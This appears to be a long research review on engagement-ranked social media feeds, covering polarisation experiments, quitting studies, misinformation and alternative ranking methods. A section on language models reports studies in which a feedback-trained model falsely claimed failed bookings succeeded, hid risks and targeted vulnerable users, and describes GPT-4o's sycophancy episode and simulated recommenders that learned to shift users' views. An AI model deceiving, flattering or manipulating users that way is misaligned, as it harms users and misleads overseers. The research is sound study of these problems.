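The thermometer results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

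### How the results can all hold

In the first two experiments, switching the ranking off changed political attitudes very little among people who had been using a ranked feed. That group included everyone in the Meta study and 3,759 of the participants on X. The conservative shift appeared among the other 1,206 people on X, who had been using the chronological feed, and the Meta study had no such group.

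Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking has a lasting influence on whom people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. As a result, the chronological feeds of those who had switched contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of use therefore keeps many of the accounts it led them to follow, and perhaps the opinions it led them to form.

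Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to a ranked one. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't measure every relevant trait, such as a desire for control.

The treatments also differed greatly in strength. The extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts that people would otherwise have seen, while a chronological feed removes far fewer. Milli and colleagues found that 38% of political tweets were hostile in Twitter's chronological feed, compared with 46% in its ranked feed. That is a cut of about 17% if both feeds contain the same number of political tweets. If feelings change in proportion to exposure, a cut of that size would warm people to the other party by about 0.4 degrees instead of 2.1. This estimate is rough because the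 two studies defined hostility differently, but it shows why switching feeds might have no detectable effect even if hostile posts do affect people. Piccardi and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a change of about 2 degrees, but would very probably have missed one of 0.4.

At the start of November 2020, during the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to push down untrustworthy sources. Researchers who later examined the period say these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reports. So for part of the experiment, people with ranked feeds had a version of the ranking that demoted untrustworthy sources more than usual. This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking shows people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies "rigorous"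 but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Is a change of opinion a harm?

The conservative shift on X is good evidence that a feed can influence political opinions, but a conservative might consider the result an improvement. People of any party can object that users didn't ask for the influence and couldn't easily see it.

The shift may also have little to do with engagement ranking in general. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Another company could rank by engagement and push opinions the other way, or in no consistent direction. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

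The extension experiment gives stronger evidence of something most people would call a harm, since it made people feel colder towards millions of their fellow citizens. However, it tested the effect of hostile posts, but not why they were in the feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. An engagement ranker might therefore increase hostility mostly by showing people more politics.

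It is unclear whether removing hostile posts reduces engagement with a platform. The preprint reports no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Six months with gentler feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on their computers. The 9,386 participants either kept their usual feeds or got one of five alternatives. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

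Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the narrowing equals roughly two and a half years' growth. Trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The Meta study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.032 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect this small. Its finding of "no measurable change" in 2020 is therefore compatible with a small change in 2024, even leaving aside differences in how the researchers altered the feeds.

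Participants with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who got extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

The result on polarisation needs some caution. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found statistically significant changes in three. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, three or more would reach the usual threshold only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Chance could more easily explain a single result that only just passed, as the one on polarisation may have. Many participants also dropped out of the surveys, and only 3,739 answered the last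 one, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

### From one person's feed to a country

These experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends and favourite authors carried on as before. If people also pick up attitudes from one another, changing everybody's feed would do more. A simple model shows how much more:

change in one person = d + b × average change among the people they talk to

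Here d is the direct effect of a person's own feed, and b is the fraction of other people's average change that the person picks up. When only one person's feed changes, the people around them hardly change, so an experiment measures d. When everyone's feed changes, the average change becomes d/(1 − b). If d is 1.5 degrees, the total is 3 degrees when b is 0.5 and 7.5 degrees when b is 0.8. Nobody knows the value of b for feeds.

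Creators could add to the effect, because they would have a reason to adapt if the ranking changed for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, for both of these reasons. They may be right, though creators could also learn to write hostile posts that the classifier doesn't detect.

The Meta experiments also lasted only three months and took place during an election campaign. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, told Marketplace that a two-year experiment, or one outside a campaign, might have given a different answer.

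It doesn't follow that feeds are a major cause of political division. Affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing party, was rising in America long before Facebook existed, so feeds can't have started the trend. Researchers also disagree about its effects. Some link it to weaker support for democratic norms and to political violence, while others find little evidence for either link.

The evidence on votes is even weaker. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who left Facebook before the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The experiment also tested leaving the platform altogether, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

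### Anger while scrolling

A feed's clearest effect on people's emotions is immediate. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues occasionally inserted into the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated both emotions higher by similar amounts. But surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect probably faded quickly.

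Neither of the longer ranking experiments that measured wellbeing found an effect on it. Stray and colleagues found none after six months of gentler feeds. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed had wellbeing 0.033 standard deviations lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from a gain of about 0.035 to a loss of about 0.10. This rules out a large average effect over seven weeks, but not one as large as the effect of quitting Facebook.

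### What happens when people quit

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report the largest experiment on quitting social media. Before the 2020 election, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts for money. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 for one week. Both groups therefore had to deactivate, which made them easier to compare. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

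Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. These small changes would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile, or lead roughly 4 people in 100 to say they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy have an average effect of about 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

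Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations. This result fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. Across this experiment and earlier studies combined, leaving Facebook raised wellbeing by an average of 0.05 standard deviations.

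Smaller trials have found larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with a total of 1,491 participants. Reducing or stopping social media use lowered depression symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41), though results varied considerably between trials. The benefits may be larger than in the Facebook and Instagram experiment because of who volunteered or what questions they answered. Participants also know when they have cut down, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. The Facebook and Instagram experiment was much larger and is the better guide to the effect on an average adult user.

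Even if we could measure the effects of quitting perfectly, we would learn little about ranking. People who left Instagram used it for about 20 minutes a day less and spent all of that time on other phone apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Some of the time went to TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which also rank by predicted engagement. The experiment therefore compared using Facebook or Instagram with using a mixture of other apps, not with living without ranked feeds.

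Allcott and colleagues cite research that found Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so feed ranking can't have caused the harm. A plausible cause is that students compared themselves with other people, which a chronological feed also gives users many chances to do.

Ranking is linked more closely to compulsive use, though the link is still incomplete. The phone experiment found a good deal of unwanted use, and ranked feeds hold people for longer. These findings don't establish that ranking causes much of the unwanted use, because no experiment described here randomised the ranking and then measured how much of the extra time people wished they had spent differently. People may have been glad to spend some of the extra time because the feed had become more interesting.

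### Teenagers and the Australian ban

The largest experiments recruited adults, so they don't settle whether social media harms children. Studies of teenagers mostly compare heavy users with light ones and can't easily show which causes which, because an unhappy teenager may turn to a phone for company. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) cites two large studies as evidence against the idea that social media is ruining children's mental health. Techdirt has argued against that idea for years, and a large sample alone can't separate cause from effect.

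*Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports on Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start using social media may matter as much for their mental health as restrictions on the platforms.

Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which began on December 10, 2025, has so far been a poor test of social media's harms because so few teenagers stopped using it. Three months into the ban, more than eight in ten were still on social media, and most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, according to a study by the country's internet regulator covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reports a similar result from another early evaluation.

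With so few teenagers quitting, even a real benefit would be hard to detect. If giving up social media improves a teenager's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, but fewer than two in ten give it up, the average improvement across all teenagers is less than 0.02, which only a huge study could detect. More than 300,000 young people will take part in research on the mental-health effects of Britain's planned ban, according to *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026). That may be enough if the British ban gets more teenagers to quit than the Australian one did. Like the deactivation experiments, the research would measure the effect of social media as a whole, because a ban removes friends' messages along with ranked feeds.

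### False beliefs and lost trust

There is no good causal evidence that clickbait spreads misinformation or destroys trust in the news, although both claims are common and plausible.

Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the Covid-19 pandemic. Before each survey, the researchers picked true and false stories that had spread widely on social media, then asked participants which were true. Participants averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Software on their devices recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, and people who used these platforms more were no worse at telling true stories from false ones.

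The study measured how long people spent on these platforms, not what they saw there, so it could miss an effect on the minority who see most of the false stories. It is also correlational. Still, it weakens the case that ordinary use leaves most people badly misinformed.

Experiments in which people quit social media have had mixed results. Li and colleagues describe one in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less accurate about politics. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left knew less about current events but were slightly better at rejecting false claims. A platform can apparently spread both news and falsehoods, so people who leave see less of both.

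Changing what appears in the feed has had even less effect on beliefs. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that the Meta project cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on their belief in false claims. In another part of the project, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Iyer reports that this had no detectable effect on trust in the media, confidence in political institutions or how accurate people thought claims were.

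None of this directly tests clickbait. In the closest experiment, by Vijaykumar, people found posts less credible when the posts read like clickbait. They were judging individual posts in a single sitting, and their distrust may even be healthy, since readers who distrust exaggerated headlines are harder to fool. A general loss of trust in journalism would be more serious, but to show it, researchers would have to change how much clickbait people see for months and then ask whether they trust news they encounter elsewhere. Facebook came close to this when it removed its clickbait penalties for a random group of users for two years, but the published result covers only how active those users were.

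Average effects can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose a headline claiming that a fruit reverses diabetes leads one reader in 10,000 to stop taking their medicine. If ten million people read it, 1,000 stop. A survey of 1,000 readers would have about a 90% chance of including none of these people, in which case the researchers would report no measurable effect.

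## Could a system that maximises engagement learn to change its users?

The 2023 experiment on X showed that a ranked feed can change its users' political views, but a ranking system can have such effects by accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that a system rewarded for clicks over time can learn to change people in ways that make them click more.

Russell argues in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the system can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" instead of showing people what they already like. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage at length. Suppose someone wants cookery posts on half of their visits and political posts on the other half, and clicks only on what they want at the time. A feed that shows one post per visit and can't tell which kind they want will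 get a click half the time. If the person comes to care only about politics, the feed can get a click every time. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system could get more clicks by making users' views more extreme.

Russell has made this claim with varying confidence. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" it is true, and that companies' secrecy prevents large-scale experiments to test it. In the spoken opening statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), Russell stated as fact that the algorithms had learned to get clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". The written version cites one study for the claim, a simulation that Russell co-wrote.

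### A less popular post that pays later

An ordinary engagement ranker predicts what a person will do with the next post. Reinforcement learning trains a system on whole sequences, such as all the posts in a session. The system takes an action (showing a post), receives a reward (a click) and gradually learns which actions lead to the largest total:

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and researchers call the system "myopic".

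Suppose a person visits twice and sees one post each time. The chance of a click is 30% for a cookery post and 20% for a political one. But seeing a political post on the first visit raises the chance of clicking on another one to 50%.

| First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Cookery | Politics | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Politics | Cookery | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
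| Politics | Politics | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

A myopic ranker shows cookery twice. A system that counts both visits equally shows politics twice, although this does worse on the first visit. In this example, planning ahead changes the choice whenever γ is above 0.5. The system needs only records in which people who saw political posts clicked on more of them later, not a theory of how people's minds change.

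Tastes can also shift without planning. If the political post had a 35% chance of a click from the start, a myopic ranker would show it straight away, and the person's taste would change just as much. A feed that fills up with politics is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned to change anyone. Planning makes a difference only when the system shows a post that is less likely to get a click now in order to get more clicks later.

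### What happened to simulated users

Making a system myopic, so that it learns only from its immediate reward, should remove its incentive to change people, but this doesn't always work. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple game in which a program cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the program's immediate reward by half a point but adds a full point in the next round. A myopic program should therefore defect, and ordinary ones almost always did.

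The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, even though each program still learned only from immediate rewards. This selection favoured programs that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed in which seeing an article increased people's interest in its topic, and people used the feed more when the top article interested them more. With the same kind of selection, the system's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so it shows only that a training method can speed them up.

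A company's product tests could have a similar effect. If engineers try several ranking systems for three months and keep the one whose users end up most active, they may choose one that changed its users, even if every system predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by moving each program between groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news feed.

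Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a learning system a more direct opportunity to change its users, who were simulated. The system recommended 30 posts to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies of real social media users.

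The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to infer a user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse for right-wing users. This strategy could produce more clicks overall. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the 75% limit, for example, the strongly left-wing user would click about 17 times in total, compared with 12 times in a feed of only left-wing posts.

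A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though it earned little more. But the random posts would have polarised some users too, so the comparison doesn't show how much a harmless feed would have earned.

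In 2023, Twitter's ranked feed showed people more posts from their political opponents. That superficially resembles the simulated strategy, but a ranker that optimises only for immediate engagement would produce the same pattern if it predicted that people would reply to those posts.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is the study Russell cited. Its simulated users started with similar tastes, which the feed could shift. Users with certain other tastes chose less randomly, so the feed could get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a myopic system, one that planned ahead, and one that planned ahead with an extra objective meant to discourage unwanted shifts. They scored the chosen posts by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random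 feed.

| Tastes used to score the posts | Myopic | Planning | Planning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but the posts users chose had a slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The myopic system also changed users' tastes, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift in tastes, but engagement was 30% lower than with the planning system without the penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement with the penalty as "slightly lower", but a company is unlikely to consider that drop slight. The high scores in the last column are unsurprising, since the researchers trained that system to do well on all three measures.

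A real company can't observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried estimating them from past choices. The estimates ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one, a planning system trained without the penalty. Its estimated combined score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36.

All three studies simulated both the feeds and the people using them. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose conditions in which a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate people, and that these conditions may not exist in real settings. Their study supports Russell's written claim that simulations suggest such manipulation, but not his spoken claim that it has already happened.

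### Are real feeds too short-sighted?

The forum post raises the serious objection that changing what people want is difficult, so random variation would swamp any benefit to the system, and it could gain more by serving the tastes people already have.

A large platform can partly overcome the problem of random variation. Suppose showing someone political posts today raises their chance of clicking on one next month from 5% to 5.1%. An experiment would need about 750,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this. A platform with a billion users could detect an effect this small for political posts in general, but probably not for each individual post. Serving existing tastes also brings clicks immediately. The objection therefore makes finely planned manipulation by a feed unlikely, but it is a weaker argument against a slow drift towards whole categories of content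 that keep people clicking.

Some deployed systems optimise for engagement beyond the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a system trained to increase engagement over a whole session produced 8.85% more video watches than one trained only for immediate engagement. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-run value of connecting a viewer with an author. On the Chinese video app Kuaishou, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Pinterest has deployed rewards for later engagement in several parts of its service, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

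These results show that planning can increase use, but not that it does so by changing people's tastes. A system could get the same gains by varying the videos so that people don't get bored.

Other evidence from real platforms doesn't settle the question either. The experiment on X didn't test whether the system had learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. On YouTube, recommendations to automated accounts didn't become more extreme over 60 videos, which counts against a steady push towards extreme tastes. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for such effects as mixed, partly because almost every study defines them differently.

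### Language models that learned to please

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a feed, because it writes a new reply for each person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot doesn't need a long horizon to learn manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to get approval from simulated users. In each round, the model learned from conversations that had received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

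In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when it reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

In another task, which comes closer to Russell's claim, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It gained approval by changing what people did, in a conversation of only two steps. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

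The researchers also tested whether the model would still learn harmful behaviour if most users gave sensible feedback. In the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) didn't change. The descriptions implied that the targeted users were gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to spot, but the model still targeted them when that hint was removed.

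The remedies worked only partly. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but began to discourage people from booking. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the total.

AI models played all the users, and the models being trained were much weaker than current ones. The researchers also tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. This supports the view that long-term manipulation is hard to learn, at least with their methods, but shorter conversations were enough to produce serious problems.

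OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users who tried it rated it positively, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

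This case shows that optimising for real people's approval can make a model's behaviour worse, but not that the model changed its users' tastes or learned to pick out vulnerable people. Its flattery was obvious enough for users to complain, whereas targeted manipulation would be harder to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 2% of them were as easy to manipulate as the simulated minority, 10 million people would be vulnerable.

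The GPT-4o case also complicates Russell's argument that planning ahead is dangerous. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and underestimated people's longer-term preferences. A system that planned further ahead might have learned that people tire of flattery, but it would also have had more to gain from lasting changes in people.

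### Manipulation or a new interest?

People's tastes change, often for the better. Someone who starts watching guitar lessons because a feed recommended them may be grateful a year later. Someone who starts watching conspiracy videos the same way may also say they are grateful. In both cases the platform's records show a new interest and more viewing. Pinterest's system even gives a reward when people adopt uses beyond their established interests, which could mean helping them find a hobby.

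A feed may also reveal a taste the user already had instead of creating one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a system which rarely shows someone a category gets little information about whether they like it. If an experiment temporarily shows them more of it, the system learns from their reactions, and their feed may stay different after the experiment ends. This can look like a change in the person, even though only the system's estimate of their taste has changed.

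Even if researchers could prove that a taste had changed, they would still have to decide which taste to judge the feed by. In the example with two visits, two cookery posts are worth 0.6 clicks. The planning system's two political posts make the feed worse if they are judged by the person's original tastes, which value them at 0.4, but better if they are judged by the tastes the person ends up with, which value them at 1.0. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. It concludes that all of them may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

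*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline system. Such limits could slow a harmful change without anyone having to decide which tastes are good. But they would restrict a sudden passion for the guitar as much as one for conspiracy theories, and someone would still have to choose the baseline. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed, which is convenient but not a very natural way to form tastes.

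Another approach is to ask whose goals the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, argues that influence can be acceptable if it is transparent, serves the person's own goals and leaves room for informed refusal. On this view, detecting influence isn't enough to identify manipulation. Asking people isn't enough either. In an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised AI assistance changed people's behaviour without detectably changing how they evaluated the AI, although one kind of personalisation made them feel more influenced.

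For chatbots, researchers can also examine the methods of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India that measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Manipulative methods are harder to identify in a feed, because it mostly selects posts that other people wrote, and every post in a manipulative sequence could be honest.

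Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test that could apply to feeds. It compares what a system learned to recommend with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. Any difference would mean the system was exploiting its influence. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching the influence off, but on a real platform they would have to estimate how people would have behaved if what they saw had not changed them.

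## Can a feed be ranked for something else, and who can require it?

A ranking score is a sum, so a company can change what its feed rewards by adding a term:

score = predicted engagement + w × Q

Q is anything the company can estimate about a post before showing it, such as the chance that the reader would call it worth their time, and w is its weight. Large platforms already add such terms. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher, guesses in Hendrix's podcast interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, adds that engagement still dominates.

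The fullest public account of the alternatives is the 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues. It grew out of an eight-hour, off-the-record workshop at which 18 people from platforms and universities discussed 20 propositions. The organisers then looked for public evidence on each proposition and found much of it in leaked Facebook documents. Where they found none, the proposition rests only on the participants' word. Cunningham and colleagues think the most promising near-term steps are wider use of surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality.

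### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Here Q is a predicted answer to a survey question about one post, like the star ratings that YouTube predicts.

A weak prediction needs a large weight to change the ranking. If half of all users say a post was worth their time, a well-calibrated model with the earlier correlation of 0.2 will mostly predict between 40% and 60%. In the earlier example of two posts about a tax rule, the provocative post led by 0.113 points. If the model predicted 55% for the careful post and 45% for the provocative one, w would have to exceed 1.13 to reverse the order. That is more than twice the weight X gave a like in August 2026.

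Using predicted survey answers in ranking can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at a workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

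Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People rarely give a rating below four out of five, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Workshop participants had also found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

Random sampling makes the surveys hard to rig, but creators could still game the model that predicts the answers. If slow, softly lit videos tend to get good answers, creators can copy the lighting, and the predictions for their videos will stay too high until the platform collects new answers.

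Buttons such as "not interested" provide similar information with less effort. According to a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company used the small "X" in the corner of each post to train a model that predicted dislikes, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Buttons are easier to abuse than surveys, since anyone can press them. Some people report or block posts to make an opponent less visible, and platforms respond by capping these signals or giving less weight to users who seem to be working together.

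### Scoring the post itself

A quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their decisions, or a simple rule. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used raters' scores, measures of how much traffic a website attracts on its own, and a count of links between websites, like the one behind Google's original search engine. The platform adds the score to the sum, or subtracts it if the score measures something bad.

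Someone can defeat a score that looks only at content by copying good content. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside America, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages for groups such as African Americans and American Christians. They mainly reposted material that had already done well. A classifier would have passed many of those posts, so platforms also score where a post came from and whether it is original. Between 60% and 80% of the posts and links on Facebook's lists of its 20 most viewed in 2021 and 2022 failed such basic checks.

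The review's most important claim for a company is that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention. The best public evidence for this is the two tests described earlier, in which Facebook removed its clickbait penalties and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Many people at the workshop worked or had worked on ranking, and may have been biased towards their own methods. But both tests used comparison groups, and the results of both eventually supported the claim.

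If quality pays, the pressure for short-term results described earlier partly explains why companies don't do more to promote it. In the Hendrix interview, Stray also blames secrecy, because companies don't share such findings with one another and smaller platforms can't run experiments large enough to find out for themselves.

None of this suggests dropping engagement from ranking altogether. Twitter kept one group of users on a newest-first feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The other users had the full ranking, including its quality terms, so predicted engagement doesn't account for the whole gap.

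### Letting people set the weights themselves

*Your feed, your values* would be a fair slogan for *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which removes predicted engagement from the formula. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values used in the audit of X. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the score is:

score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

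Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbour's charity run that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 points. A post showing off a new car that scores 0 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −3.

The model's labels are about as good as a person's. They differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 on average, while an individual rater differed from the other raters' mean by 1.07. Both errors are large on a scale that ends at 6, because people disagree about which values a post expresses.

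Researchers ran two experiments in 2025 with people's own X feeds. In the first, 141 participants saw two versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and identified the value-ranked one 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted in the ranking. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one and 50% for guessing. People who balance several values, such as caring, ambition and tradition, may therefore struggle to notice the change in their feed.

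Recognising a feed also doesn't mean preferring it. Each participant used the system in a single session, so nobody experienced the resulting feed over time. The posts came from X's For You feed, which had already selected them largely for engagement.

Creators who learn about the method could exploit it, because the labels depend on a post's text, images and links, not on who wrote it. For example, a seller of dubious supplements could put an advertisement in a story about looking after a grandmother to raise the post's score for caring.

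People could also use the sliders to shut out everyone who disagrees with them, much as Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The paper suggests limiting how far any user can push a value above or below its usual level across the population.

### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. One simple version gives a post the lower of its approval rates in two groups.

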